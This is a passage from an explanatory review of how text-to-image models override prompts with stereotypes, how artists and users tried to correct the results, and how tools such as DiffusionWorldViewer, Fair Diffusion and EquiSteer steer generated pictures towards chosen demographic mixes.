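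DALL-E had similar problems, even though it already had safeguards against stereotypes. When prompted for "a disabled woman leading a meeting", it produced an image in which the visibly disabled woman appeared to be listening to somebody else. Replacing "disabled" with "blonde" produced a woman leading the meeting, which shows that the model could draw a woman in that role.

Bianchi and colleagues mostly give examples rather than success rates for these prompts, so their study shows that prompts were overridden but not how often. They also note that a Google search found a photograph of an African man in front of an ornate house, so such pictures existed on the web, whether or not the model had learned from them.

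In a better-known case a year later, the social scientist Arsenii Alenichev, with Patricia Kingori and Koen Peeters Grietens, wanted to reverse the "white saviour" image, in which a white helper rescues suffering Black people. According to Ethox, a bioethics centre at the University of Oxford, they used Midjourney 5.1 and published the results in *The Lancet Global Health* in August 2023. They asked for images of Black African doctors giving food, vaccines or medicine to poor or sick white children.

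Michigan Public reports that the children were nearly always Black, and that the doctors were white in 22 of more than 350 pictures. Another 152 pictures, meant to show traditional African healers helping white children, included 25 with white men in beads and bold prints. Only one picture in the experiment showed a Black figure caring for a white child.

Ethox illustrates the result with a white doctor among Black children, a reversal of the request that occurred in about 6% of the pictures of doctors, according to the reported figures. In most of the others, Midjourney apparently drew a Black doctor as requested but made the children Black instead of white. Almost every picture therefore failed to match the prompt, but the failures suggest a strong link between suffering children and Blackness more than a tendency to draw doctors as white.

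Midjourney handled each half of the request well on its own, producing Black African doctors in one picture and suffering white children in another. It had learned both, but it couldn't combine them. The stereotype may have been too strong, or the model may have been bad at matching each adjective to the right person. To help distinguish these explanations, one could ask for white doctors and Black children and see whether that request failed as often. Alenichev said he hadn't designed a rigorous study, and the published accounts don't mention such a comparison.

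The team also asked for "HIV patient receiving care", and 148 of the 150 patients were Black. This prompt didn't mention race, so the pictures show the model's default rather than the model overriding an instruction.

### Do newer models still override prompts?

Dai and colleagues made the missing comparison in 2026. Besides the prompts that left an attribute open, they wrote one for each scene that asked for the stereotype and one that asked for its opposite, such as a Black or a white person sprinting on a track. Qwen-Image, a model from 2025, made three pictures for each prompt. The researchers then grouped the scenes by how many of the three open-prompt pictures had shown the stereotype:

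| Open-prompt pictures showing the stereotype | Success when asked for the stereotype | Success when asked for the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 38% | about 38% |
| One or two | 80.9% | about 53% |
| All three | 97.3% | about 54% |

The model overrides prompts in favour of the stereotype. In the bottom row, the last two columns differ by more than 40 points, whereas they should be about equal in every row if the model were just bad at following instructions. The difference was just as large in new pictures that weren't used to group the scenes. Stable Diffusion 3 showed the same pattern, with a gap of up to 58.6 points.

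However, a stronger default changed how the opposite request failed but didn't make it fail more often. Where the default was strongest, 31.0% of the pictures that should have shown the opposite showed the stereotype instead, compared with 2.8% where there was no default. In the remaining failures, the judge saw neither attribute. The opposite request's success rate is lowest in the top row, probably because that group contains many attributes that are hard to draw or recognise.

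The 54% success rate is an average, and some prompts seem never to work, so trying again may not help. If every prompt had a 54% chance on each attempt, four attempts would all fail only about 4% of the time. But when Dai and colleagues asked for "a woman mover helping with relocation", every picture they sampled showed a man.

The evidence is thinner for the leading commercial products. Dai and colleagues also tested GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2, but only with the prompts that left the attribute open. GPT Image 2's pictures matched those prompts 99.6% of the time, which shows that it follows instructions well when they don't contradict a stereotype. Nano Banana 2 returned no picture for 21.2% of the requests, mostly ones involving race, religion or profession. More careful wording may not help if a filter blocks the subject.

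No one seems to have published a repeat of Alenichev's experiment that reports counts for a current product. Sadki (2026), in *Artificial intelligence, real racism*, describes a February 2026 panel at which Alenichev presented experiments with Midjourney. A complex prompt eventually produced Black doctors with white children, but in later rounds the doctor became white and the children Black. Sadki doesn't give the Midjourney version or the number of pictures, so this is weak evidence about today's models. If the experiments were recent, they suggest that Midjourney can now produce the scene, but not reliably.

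### The model never learned it

A Chinese writer in de Groote and Riccio's study wanted a picture of men placing small cups for baijiu, a strong Chinese spirit, in front of a tombstone. She tried to describe the scene precisely in Chinese, but she couldn't get the right cups, and the men had Western hairstyles. The artist who had solved the problem with the kimono thought the girl in her new picture looked Chinese or Vietnamese, not Japanese. In both cases, the model may have seen too few examples, or examples with captions too vague to teach it the difference.

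It is hard to prove that a model never learned something, because a failed request shows only that one wording didn't work. Asking for the thing on its own is a better test, and in Alenichev's case it showed that the model had learned it. If Stable Diffusion 3 couldn't draw a baijiu cup on an empty table, adding detail about the tombstone wouldn't help.

Claims that a model is incapable of something often go further than the evidence. Bianchi and colleagues suggest that Stable Diffusion was "fundamentally unable" to separate poverty from Blackness, whatever the prompt said, but they tried only a few prompts. Sadki calls the system incapable of imagining reversed roles just after reporting that a complex prompt had produced them. Midjourney could make Afegbua's runway pictures once he stopped relying on words alone, which is another reason for caution.

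### How did the artists cope?

The artists in de Groote and Riccio's study came from seven countries and worked in fields such as film, design and writing. Each chose a subject they expected the model to stereotype, misrepresent or censor, described the picture they had in mind, and then talked aloud while trying to produce it. They could make at most ten pictures. The website they used made a new picture from scratch after every change to the prompt, so they couldn't keep a good picture and adjust one part of it.

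Many of the pictures looked like advertising. The AI researcher they showed was young, white and polished, and seemed to be posing. A designer who asked for a café owner got smiling, pretty people, though the owners she knew were often tired. Some pictures were also sexualised. A request for a Māori woman produced bare shoulders and scanty clothes, and two gay men kissing were shown undressed while a straight couple was shown clothed.

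Nearly all the artists worked by trial and error, adding and removing words after each picture. The Argentinian artist tried "fully clothed" after specifying a street had failed, but that failed too. He finally got a clothed man by asking for a man from Japan, over thirty-five, in the mountains in winter. De Groote and Riccio credit the mountains, but he had changed several things at once, so any of them could have been responsible.

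Corrections also had side effects, as earlier tests of naming one attribute suggested they would. When the artist from the games industry made her researcher Japanese to escape the white default, the image changed from a bright office to one where it was dark outside. She read this as a stereotype about overwork in Japan. The designer asked for a tired café owner and varied only the woman's origin or hair colour. The blonde owners often smiled and posed, while the Gambian and Latin American ones looked serious and busy. These comparisons involve only a handful of pictures, so chance may explain some of the differences.

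Before generating any images, a Pakistani filmmaker dropped the idea of depicting a religious figure from Islam because he feared a caricature. He instead described an anonymous man with a camel in the desert. One picture showed the man with a camel's head in his hands. The filmmaker thought some Muslims might find it offensive because it resembled an episode from the battle of Karbala. No one could have predicted this from a list of stereotypes, and a user without his background might have taken it for an ordinary glitch.

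Because the artists picked subjects that they expected to go wrong, the study can't show how often ordinary prompts fail. Stable Diffusion 3 was also an old model by 2026. The study is more useful for showing how much effort it takes to correct a failed image. Even people who work with images for a living used much of their allowance to remove things they had never asked for. There were a few pleasant surprises, such as the model making the café owner a woman by default.

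### What can four pictures show?

Products often return a few pictures at a time, and users draw conclusions from them. In Balestri's audit, 70.6% of the people that GPT Image 1.5 drew were men. If each picture is an independent draw with that chance, a set of four contains only men

0.706⁴ = 0.248

or about 25% of the time. A balanced model does the same 0.5⁴ = 6% of the time. Four men in a row are therefore some evidence of a skew, but a balanced model will produce them for one user in sixteen.

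Users can just as easily make the opposite mistake. The skewed model returns two men and two women 26% of the time, slightly more often than it returns four men. One user could reasonably conclude that it draws only men, while another using the same prompt concludes that it is fair.

With 100 pictures the two models are much easier to tell apart. A user who called the model skewed whenever she counted more than 60 men would be wrong less than 2% of the time, whichever of the two she had. (For "a person" alone, with 63.7% men, four men would turn up only 16% of the time.)

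Chance can make a model seem unable to produce something. If school uniforms appear in 20% of its pictures, a set of four will have none 41% of the time, and the user may wrongly decide that the model can't produce them. Changing the prompt after every picture makes this worse, because she has only one picture for each version. If the next one happens to include uniforms, she will probably credit the last word she changed.

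### When user and model share a stereotype

All of this assumes the user notices that the image differs from what she meant. But Barve and colleagues found that stereotyped pictures often matched what people expected. One East Asian woman was unsure what people from Bangladesh look like, so she based her mental image on Indian friends. She expected dark skin and facial hair, and said of a picture with a beard and traditional clothes, "I'll probably just take it that way."

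The researchers also had GPT-4o rewrite the prompts to remove stereotypes. For example, "A photo of a Bangladeshi person" became a request for a portrait of a confident, smartly dressed person in a city. GPT-4o then checked the pictures against a list of possible stereotypes, and the share it found fell from 0.36 to 0.14 for nationalities and from 0.35 to 0.11 for occupations. Yet the 17 participants showed almost no overall preference between the old and new pictures. They preferred the new ones in 47% of 153 comparisons and the old ones in 43%, with no clear preference in the rest.

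These comparisons measured preference, and participants sometimes chose a picture because it was more attractive or easier to relate to. The finding that stereotyped pictures matched expectations comes from the interviews, with no count of how many participants said so. Seventeen people recruited through Reddit in one country are also too few to show how common such expectations are.

If a user intends a stereotype and the model returns it, the prompt has succeeded. Rewriting that prompt can create a gap between the image the user meant and the one the model produces. Rewriting "a photo of a felon" lowered the share of stereotypes from 0.77 to 0.33, but the new images seemed to Barve and colleagues to have drifted from the request.

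A picture can match one user's expectation and still be inaccurate. Somebody from Bangladesh might object to a picture that the East Asian participant would have accepted. A user's expectation might also change after she sees alternatives, as it did for the man who changed his mind about "a beautiful person". But a user who gets what she expects has no reason to look for alternatives, and she is unlikely to report the picture as a failure.

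## What happened when users could see and edit a model's defaults?

The artists in de Groote and Riccio's study could change only the prompt and had to infer the model's defaults from at most ten pictures. DiffusionWorldViewer, which De Simone and colleagues built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2023, counts the people of each kind in a model's pictures and lets the user ask for a different mix. An earlier website, the Fair Diffusion Explorer, let users compare ordinary and gender-balanced pictures of various professions, but only from a ready-made selection. De Simone and colleagues seem to have run the first detailed test of what people do when they can enter any prompt and choose the mix.

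The tool runs on Stable Diffusion, and newer models are better. A current model might not make the same drawing mistakes, but people would probably still struggle to decide which mix they wanted.

### Bar charts and four edits

On the left half of the screen, the user types a prompt and gets five pictures from Stable Diffusion. A program called FairFace assigns the person in each picture one of two genders, one of seven races and one of nine age bands, from 0–2 to 70 and over. Three bar charts next to the pictures show the totals.

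On the right, she chooses a target distribution, which states what share of the pictures each group should have, and gets five edited pictures. She has four options:

| Edit | Target distribution |
|---|---|
| Parity | The same share for every gender, race and age band |
| US demographics | The shares in the US population, from census figures |
| Absolute | Equal shares for the groups whose boxes she ticks |
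| Relative | A point between the model's own default and parity, set with a slider |

If a user chooses the absolute option and ticks "Female", three races and three age bands, the target is a set of pictures showing only women, split equally among the three races and equally among the three age bands.

The slider is harder to interpret. In one published example, women make up a quarter of the people at the start, and the chart shows 35% when the slider is 0.82 of the way to parity. A straight-line blend would give 45.5%.

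### From dice to pictures

The tool turns these shares into instructions for each picture by randomly drawing a gender, a race and an age, using the target shares as the odds. *What is a Fair Diffusion Model?*, an earlier version of the paper (2023), calls these draws "weighted dice throws". They might produce "female person", "black person" and "0–3 year old person", and the tool then pushes the picture towards all three concepts.

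It does this with semantic guidance, a method that Brack, Friedrich and colleagues (2023), in *SEGA*, developed from classifier-free guidance. In each round of generation, the program makes an extra noise estimate for each concept, as though the concept were the prompt, and adds a push to the usual formula:

estimate = unconditional + w × (conditional − unconditional) + push

push = s × M × (concept − unconditional)

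s sets the strength of the push. M is a filter that keeps only the places where the concept makes the largest difference and sets the rest to zero. For example, if the differences are 0.1, −0.2, 3.0, 0.3 and −0.1, the filter keeps only the largest, and s = 4, then the push is 0, 0, 12, 0, 0. The program adds the pushes for several concepts together, and subtracts a push to steer away from a concept.

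Brack and colleagues found that changing 1% to 5% of the numbers is usually enough to make the desired edit. Because each concept affects so few of them, several edits can work together without interfering much. The program can also wait for some rounds before it starts editing, so that the layout of the picture forms first. Changing the prompt instead often produces an entirely different picture.

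They illustrate this by starting with "a portrait of a king", steering away from "male" and towards "female", and getting a queen. In *Fair Diffusion*, Friedrich, Schramowski and colleagues (2023) used the same pair of pushes to balance men and women in pictures of occupations, choosing the direction for each picture by coin flip. DiffusionWorldViewer, as its developers describe it, only adds concepts. It would push towards "female person" without also pushing away from "male person", which may make its gender edits weaker.

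Semantic guidance did well in its developers' own test. They generated 250 faces and tried to add ten attributes, one at a time. Human raters judged 95% of the edits successful overall. The rate was 100% for gender, 91% for grey hair and 82% for baldness. When the developers made four changes at once, all four succeeded in 91% of pictures for one combination and 76% for another.

These were plain portraits, though, and the ten attributes didn't include race or age. DiffusionWorldViewer applies the method to race and age in scenes with surgeons, chief executives and cartoon children, so its success rate could be much lower.

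### What random draws do to five pictures

Even if every edit worked, a set of five draws often wouldn't match the mix on the chart. If the target is an equal split between two genders, at least four of the five draws will be the same gender 37.5% of the time. If the target is seven equally likely races, all five draws will differ only 15% of the time. A group that makes up 6% of the target will be missing from the set 73% of the time.

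Six participants in the user study said that the parity or US options didn't produce the representation they expected. One of them, a robotics student, asked how the tool worked and suggested fixing the numbers in advance instead of leaving them to chance. That would help with a set of five pictures, although such a set can't be exactly half women.

Random draws also combine attributes without regard to the prompt. Parity gives each age band a one-in-nine chance, so 71.5% of sets of five would include at least one instruction to show a child under ten. De Simone and colleagues report that a participant who asked for the face of a software developer wanted to vary race and gender but not age, because a toddler with that job made no sense to her. The tool did not let users switch off just one of the three attributes.

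### The user study

De Simone and colleagues interviewed 18 people for 45 minutes to an hour each. They say the participants represented ten countries, though their table lists nine. Twelve were students, six gave the United States as their country, and nobody was over 49. All but one had used an image generator before.

The interviewers first asked about each person's work and how much representation mattered in it. Participants then tried two or three prompts in the left half of the tool, saying beforehand what they expected to see. Finally, they opened the right half, chose the edit that best matched their worldview and commented on the new pictures.

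Interviews like these are good at uncovering the kinds of problems users have. If one user in ten had a particular difficulty, a random sample of 18 users would include at least one person with that difficulty 85% of the time. Interviews are much worse at measuring how common a problem or preference is. Even in a random sample, 5 people out of 18 would be compatible with a true share from about 10% to 53%, and some of these participants came from the researchers' own mailing lists.

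The study also had no control group, so it can't show that the tool caused participants' reactions. For example, an illustrator from Poland asked for "a family dinner" and got a family like her own. This made her wonder how the model would show other people, and she realised that she drew only people who looked like her. The tool may have prompted that thought, but the interviewer had also just asked her to compare the model's worldview with hers. A control group could have answered the same questions while using an ordinary image generator.

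Later studies compared other tools with a baseline. In *Varif.ai to Vary and Verify User-Driven Diversity in Scalable Image Generation* (2025), each participant used both the new tool and plain prompts, in random order. The 128 participants in *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) each used either the new method or a baseline. De Simone and colleagues showed everyone the plain pictures before the edited ones, and they didn't count how many edited pictures matched what the person wanted.

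### Whose surroundings did the model show?

Eleven of the 18 participants, all from outside the United States, found that the pictures didn't fit their own geographical setting. The seven who found that they did were the six Americans and the Polish illustrator.

A split this neat is very unlikely to be chance, but the researchers did the sorting themselves and knew where everyone came from. They describe the eleven as users from "non-western geographical contexts", although one of them was Greek. Images that matched a user's setting could still fail to match the user in other ways. An American in the group of seven asked for a fashion blogger and got mostly thin women in front of a city. She wanted controls for body type so the pictures could reflect people like her.

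A participant from Kenya entered the prompt "A female maasai warrior herding their cattle in Nairobi". He thought the pictures showed the warriors accurately, but the setting was a savanna, and he had expected Nairobi's skyline. He said he often had this problem with pictures of Kenya and worked around it by blending several images or asking for an Afro-fusion style.

His experience of many pictures is better evidence than this one prompt, which gives the model conflicting cues. Maasai warriors and cattle suggest open country, and the model may have given them more weight than "Nairobi". Asking for a street in Nairobi would have been a clearer test of what the model associates with the city.

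An Egyptian designer who used image generators daily tried a prompt from his own work, asking for an architectural photograph of the Karnak temple in Luxor. The model returned large columns, and he questioned whether they reflected Egyptian architecture at all. In his experience, image generators did well with Zaha Hadid's architecture but struggled even with the pyramids. He blamed European colonisers, who had documented much of Egypt's heritage and in his view often got it wrong. He thought good work in a particular style needs a model made entirely for it.

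The study doesn't test his explanation. A shortage of pyramid pictures seems an unlikely cause, because the commercial systems in Urman and colleagues' audit readily added pyramids to prompts about Egypt. A model can associate a country with a monument and still draw the monument badly.

Both men found these mismatches by looking at the pictures. The bar charts cover only gender, race and age, so they couldn't have shown a missing skyline or a badly drawn temple, and none of the four edits could have fixed either.

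### The real world or an ideal one?

All the participants paused when the interviewers asked them to choose an edit, and said that it was a difficult question. De Simone and colleagues report these choices:

| Choice | Participants |
|---|---|
| US demographics | 5 |
| Absolute | 5 |
| Undecided between parity and US demographics | 4 |
| Undecided between relative and US demographics | 1 |

That leaves three people unaccounted for. Many participants also chose different edits for different prompts, so describing each person by a single choice simplifies what they did.

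The four who hesitated between parity and US demographics weren't sure whether a picture should show the real world or an ideal one. The American who asked for a picture of a fashion blogger chose US demographics because she wanted the variety of people she would see in the street. A participant from India applied parity to "A photo of a rapper who's won a grammy" because he thought it might inspire people who aren't yet among the winners. He said, "just because it hasn't happened doesn't mean you shouldn't represent it."

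The menu's "real world" option was also limited to the population of the United States. Eight participants wanted to choose the demographics of other places or communities. Even for prompts about Americans, the census gives the wrong ages for fashion bloggers or surgeons, because it includes children and retired people.

People who chose the absolute option usually had a definite picture in mind or wanted to show a particular minority or themselves, which didn't require a view of what the world is or should be like. A Greek product manager used it after asking for images of the head of a cosmetics company and getting only light-skinned women.

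In the reported figures, nobody settled on parity as a general choice, although the Indian participant used it for individual prompts. The sample is too small to show that users dislike parity, but many of these users had reasons to want something different, which counts against building a tool that offers only parity.

### How parity turned a child into an older woman

One of the paper's case studies came from a conversation with a designer from India who was preparing a presentation about children in science. In it, the user asks for "a young child doing a science experiment" in the style of a "blobby illustration". All five pictures show boys. Three of the boys look light-skinned, and the drawing style makes the other two hard to judge.

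She selects the parity option because it offers equal numbers of boys and girls and of each race. The new set seems to show two girls, two boys and one child whose gender is unclear. But one picture now shows an older woman, because parity also applies to age.

The age draws should have caused far more trouble than that. Six of the nine age bands start at 20 or later, so on average the tool should have pushed 3.3 of the five pictures towards an adult. The chance that it drew an adult age for at most one picture is only 4.5%, so it most likely drew several, but semantic guidance failed to make the other children look older. A more effective steering method would have given this user mostly adults.

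She then switches to the absolute option and ticks both genders, every race and the age band 3–9. This keeps parity for gender and race and limits age to the range she meant. One child now looks more feminine and another more masculine, a third picture returns to its original form, and a fourth is still ambiguous.

Finally, she ticks only "Black" and "Southeast Asian" because she expects such children at her presentation. Two pictures now seem to show Southeast Asian children. Another shows someone who looks Asian but older than nine, the fourth remains ambiguous, and in the last, the smoke from the beaker has turned into a person's head.

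None of the five pictures clearly shows a Black child. If both races were equally likely, there would be only a 3% chance that the tool never picked "black person" in a set of five, so the edit probably failed at least once. De Simone and colleagues conclude that the absolute option let the user match her expectations more closely. That seems right about age in the previous step, but only two of the five pictures in the last set showed what she wanted.

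### Other edits that failed

A second case produced better results. Stable Diffusion returned five light-skinned men for the prompt "a photo of a CEO of a silicon valley start up". After the user ticked "Female", "Black" and two age bands from 30 to 49, all five pictures showed people of colour. Three looked like women and two were ambiguous, although the tool should have pushed all five towards "female person".

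The Kenyan participant, whose comments inspired this case, called the tool "a game changer". He had given up on making birthday posters of his friends because he couldn't get their skin tones and features right. His reaction shows how frustrating he had found prompts, but not how often the tool would work over months of use.

Some edits barely changed the images. When one participant applied parity to "A photo of a surgeon", the new pictures looked much like the old ones. He suspected the model had learned too narrow a range of surgeons for the edit to work.

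Several users also noticed that people looked worse in the edited pictures. Brack and colleagues had found the opposite using FID, an automatic score that compares a set of pictures with real photographs, where lower is better. Editing improved the score of their generated faces from 117.7 to 59.9, apparently by removing small flaws. But the starting score was very poor, and a method that improves portraits can still damage small figures in busy scenes.

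An architectural designer tried both prompts and edits to get a picture of a woman walking past an ornate building. The first two women to appear had light skin, which didn't fit the neighbourhood. Adding "young" and "of color" to the prompt changed the layout of several pictures and turned one woman into a tree. The designer then went back to the earlier prompt and ticked "Female", "Black" and "20–29" instead. One figure's skin tone seemed to change as intended, but the pictures were duller and the building lost detail.

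### Could users trust the charts?

FairFace learned from real photographs, and it did badly on generated pictures. De Simone and colleagues describe both the pictures and the charts in their screenshots, so the two can be compared:

| Prompt | The five pictures | The charts |
|---|---|---|
| A happy retirement home | Light-skinned people with white hair | Three East Asian and two white; four aged 20–29 |
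| A start-up CEO | Light-skinned, middle-aged men | Two Black, two Middle Eastern and one East Asian; one woman; all aged 20–29 |
| A child doing an experiment | Boys | One girl; two people aged 20–29 |

Participants complained mainly about the race labels and found errors in age and gender less noticeable. But a chart that shows four out of five people in a retirement home as being in their twenties is badly wrong about age too.

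These errors matter most for relative editing, because it starts from FairFace's counts. For the CEOs, a slider near zero should leave the mix almost unchanged. But the charts show two of the five as Black, so the tool would push about two pictures towards "black person", even though nobody in the original pictures looked Black.

Most participants dealt with the problem by ignoring the charts and judging the pictures by eye. This is easy with five pictures, and it suggests the charts added little to what people could already see. The exception was a participant from Chile who has difficulty recognising faces. He relied on the labels more than anyone else and found them useful, but he was probably the least able to notice when they were wrong.

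Charts would be more useful for larger sets. *When Cars Have Stereotypes* (2025), an audit of newer models such as GPT Image-1 and Imagen 4, comes with a viewer that shows 20 pictures in a row for each combination of model, object and group. A user who has to wait for every picture may not want 20, but five are too few to tell a default from chance.

### Which categories belong on the list?

Two participants were satisfied with controls for gender, race and age. Others wanted more genders and races, or controls for clothing, emotions, body type, wealth and background. A participant who was building a dataset for detecting suspicious behaviour outside people's homes needed a range of urban and suburban settings, which mattered as much to him as the people.

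The tool's categories came from its classifier. To chart and edit an attribute, the developers needed a program that could recognise it and words that could describe it to the image model. De Simone and colleagues considered using skin tone instead of race, but found no precise words for the shades on the Monk scale. They ended up using FairFace's racial categories, which many users strongly criticised.

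One participant, a student from China, objected that no list could be complete, because people differ in endless ways. Two genders, seven races and nine age bands already make 126 combinations. Adding three body types, three levels of wealth and three settings would make 3,402, and someone could still point to a missing category.

But a user needs only the few attributes that matter for her picture, not a complete list. Semantic guidance accepts any description in words, so a tool could let her type "Nairobi skyline" as a concept, though the edit might not work. She would lose the chart if no classifier recognised skylines, but the charts were the least reliable part of the tool. Typing in concepts doesn't help with attributes she hasn't thought of, which is where a ready-made list is most useful.

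Another approach doesn't require anyone to list the categories in advance. The method in *Fully Unsupervised Self-debiasing of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) finds groupings in the image model's own internal representations and steers generation so that they become equally common. However, people may not care about the groupings it finds, and making them equally common is itself a choice of target distribution, so the Kenyan participant would still have to ask for his skyline.

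## What other methods let users impose their own representation?

DiffusionWorldViewer pushed the generation process towards groups from a fixed menu. Other methods change only the prompt, steer generation in more refined ways, or change the model itself. Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026) describe the trade-off between them in *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*. Anyone can change a prompt, even in a closed product such as ChatGPT, but this leaves the model's associations unchanged. Retraining can alter those associations, but it requires computing power and a copy of the model's weights (the numbers set during training).

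### Phrases that ask for variety

In 2022, Hritik Bansal and colleagues added phrases they called ethical interventions, such as "irrespective of gender", to prompts for three early models, and the pictures became more varied. The method needs no technical skill, but a phrase like this doesn't specify how many people of each kind the user wants.

The method can also overshoot. *Who Defines Fairness?* (Nizam and Davis, 2026) tested a version of it on 30 occupations with Realistic Vision, a variant of Stable Diffusion tuned for photographic pictures. Between 77% and 93% of the people had dark skin, depending on the status of the job, compared with the 33% expected from equal shares of light, medium and dark skin. Nizam and Davis attribute this to the training captions. Web authors rarely mention light skin, they argue, so "light skin" has little effect on the model, while "dark skin" has a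 strong one. This would be another case of markedness, though they didn't check the captions.

### Declaring a mix

In Nizam and Davis's own method, the user declares a target distribution and the software writes prompts to match:

1. The user chooses equal shares, statistics for a country or the world, or shares of her own.
2. If she wants statistics, a language model supplies figures, with sources and an estimate of its confidence.
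3. The program writes a separate prompt for each group, such as "a doctor who is Asian", and divides the pictures among the prompts in proportion.
4. The image model generates the pictures as usual.

For doctors, one published example has 55.2% White, 19.7% Asian, 5.8% Black and 19.3% "Other". In a set of 50 pictures, that comes to 27, 10, 3 and 10. (It is unclear what prompt would produce an "Other" doctor.)

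A student in De Simone and colleagues' study suggested fixing the numbers like this instead of leaving them to chance. Fixed numbers work well for 50 pictures but badly for five. Under the same rounding rule, a set of five has three White doctors, one Asian, one "Other" and no Black doctor, however often the user repeats the request. Random draws would include a Black doctor in 26% of sets. A program could avoid this by keeping a running count across sets.

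To measure how well the pictures match the target, Nizam and Davis use

alignment error = (p₁ − q₁)² + (p₂ − q₂)² + (p₃ − q₃)² + …

where each p is a group's share of the pictures and each q its share of the target. Suppose the target is equal thirds of light, medium and dark skin. Shares of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 give an error of 0.134 + 0.018 + 0.054 = 0.207 (before rounding each term), while shares of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 give 0.012. A perfect match scores 0, and a set in which everyone has the same skin tone scores 0.667.

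By chance alone, a model that draws the three tones with equal odds has an average error of 0.013 over sets of 50 pictures and 0.13 over sets of five. The score is therefore of little use to someone who makes only a few pictures.

Nizam and Davis compared ordinary prompts with prompts for equal shares, using four models that were all old by 2026. The errors are averages over the 30 occupations:

| Model | Ordinary prompts | Prompts for equal shares |
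|---|---|---|
| Realistic Vision | 0.129 | 0.030 |
| SDXL Turbo | 0.147 | 0.013 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.039 | 0.012 |
| DALL-E 2 | 0.029 | 0.007 |

For high-status jobs such as judge, the share of people in Realistic Vision's images with the two darkest of six skin types rose from under 2% to 30%. The paper's exact error figures are less reliable. It gives an error of 0.179 for those jobs with ordinary prompts, but the shares it reports imply an error of at least 0.227.

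Another problem is that the prompts for occupations named racial groups, while the error measures skin tone. Equal numbers of White, Asian and Black people needn't produce equal numbers of light, medium and dark faces, so a user who asked for the racial mix of a country's doctors couldn't use the error to check directly whether she got it.

Even when the images match the requested proportions, the people within a group can look alike. In one test, Nizam and Davis requested a mix that was 80% Black, 10% Indian, 5% White and 5% Asian. Of the 50 people generated, 43 had the darkest skin type and none had either of the two next-darkest types. Nizam and Davis didn't check whether naming a group changed the clothes or the setting, as it did for the artist whose Japanese researcher was shown working at night.

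### Why one rewritten prompt isn't enough

*KG-FairDiff* (2026) presents a program that automatically rewrites prompts to aim for equal shares. The program looks up relevant entries in a collection of about 1,200 statements about stereotypes and cultures, and GPT-4o then rewrites the prompt. The program accepts the new prompt if GPT-4o rates it as fair enough and its embedding stays close to the original's. Otherwise, it tries again, up to five times.

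The method made pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5 more varied in race, but it had the opposite effect on three commercial models. The study expresses variety as an effective number of groups, which would be 7 if all seven racial categories were equally common:

| Model | Original prompts | Rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1 | 3.97 | 3.52 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.55 | 3.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.73 | 3.19 |

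Ages became more varied for two of the three and barely changed for Gemini 3 Pro.

The developers suspect that the rewritten prompts clash with diversity measures built into some of the products. Another possible reason is that one prompt can't describe a mix of groups. The developers' example prompt adds "male" and "middle-aged", and a model that follows instructions closely will apply both to every picture. Writing a separate prompt for each group avoids this, although Nizam and Davis didn't test their method on current products.

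### Questions instead of prompts

A declared mix helps only users who know which mix they want. *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* describes a program for people who recognise what they want when they see it but can't describe it. In the paper's example, a user types "an app icon for hiking". The program asks what the main element should be and shows pictures of mountains, backpacks, boots and trails. She clicks one, or chooses "Other" and types her own answer. After more questions like this, a language model turns her answers into a detailed prompt.

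To choose a question, a language model imagines various things the user might have in mind. The program then scores each possible question:

gain = α × H

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

Each p is the estimated probability of one answer, and α is the estimated effect of the question on how well the picture matches the user's intention. H, the entropy, is highest when all the answers are equally likely. Suppose a user types "a school", and the language model estimates a 50% chance that she wants uniforms and a 95% chance that she wants a blackboard. With logarithms to base 2, H is 1 for the uniforms and 0.29 for the blackboard. If α is the same for both questions, the program asks about the uniforms.

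This saves time, but it could hide the defaults that a user would want to change. If the language model's default is that families eat breakfast on chairs, the program's questions will probably never mention the floor. The user can add the floor to a list of requirements on the screen, but she has to think of it herself. The sample pictures come from the image model too, so they can only show her what it already draws.

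The developers first tested the program on 29 professional design tasks, with a language model playing the user. Similarity between the generated picture and the intended one rose from 0.471 to 0.613. A simpler version, in which a language model picked the questions without the formula, reached 0.596, so most of the benefit seems to come from asking questions.

In the 128-person study, participants had up to 15 minutes to make a picture and then rated how well the system helped them get what they wanted. The average total was 21.84 out of 28 with the questions, 19.8% higher than the 18.23 with ordinary prompts. Reported effort was not significantly higher with the questions. With ordinary prompts, people who used image generators at least weekly gave higher ratings than the rest (19.73 against 17.56), but with the questions both groups averaged about 21.8. The sample was too small to establish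 that beginners benefit more.

Participants rated their own results, and the tasks involved subjects such as logos, posters and bedrooms. The study doesn't show whether the questions would help someone depict the people of her home town accurately, but they can help her work out what she wants. One participant expanded a 21-word description of a bedroom to 160 words, adding colours and materials. Another said the process "helped me tease out details I had not thought of."

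### Steering the generation process

Fair Diffusion, the 2023 method that randomly chooses each person's gender, acts during generation, so it can help when a model overrides even a better prompt. Users can set the odds to match any target distribution. They need a model they can run themselves, because the program has to intervene in the rounds of noise removal.

Gaintseva, Achara and colleagues (2026), in *EquiSteer*, compared Fair Diffusion with a method of their own, also called EquiSteer. They generated 1,000 pictures for each of eight occupations with Stable Diffusion 1.5, aiming for equal numbers of men and women. Four of the occupations show how uneven the results were:

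| Occupation and group counted | No steering | Fair Diffusion | EquiSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives: women | 3.0% | 45.2% | 48.3% |
| Pilots: women | 15.0% | 73.9% | 41.6% |
| Teachers: men | 22.2% | 20.5% | 42.1% |
| Nurses: men | 0.7% | 16.2% | 43.2% |

Across all eight occupations, the share of men differed from 50% by an average of 40.3 percentage points without steering, 16.7 with Fair Diffusion and 5.1 with EquiSteer. If a fair coin decides the direction, about half of the nurses should be pushed towards "male", but only 16.2% were men, so about two thirds of those pushes must have failed. For pilots, the pushes towards "female" were too strong.

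Fair Diffusion had similar problems with skin tone in Nizam and Davis's tests. It did better than their own method on moderate-status jobs, with an error of 0.009 compared with 0.027. But on low-status jobs, where Realistic Vision already generated many people with dark skin, it raised the error from 0.087 to 0.170.

EquiSteer works in the cross-attention layers, the parts of the network where the words of the prompt influence the picture. Its developers first run pairs of prompts with and without an attribute, such as "male", and record how the network's internal numbers differ. The difference is a steering vector for that attribute. During generation, the program does the following:

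1. It measures how strongly the internal numbers match each attribute's vector. A strong match means that the prompt already specifies the attribute, so the program leaves the picture alone.
2. Otherwise, it draws an attribute at random.
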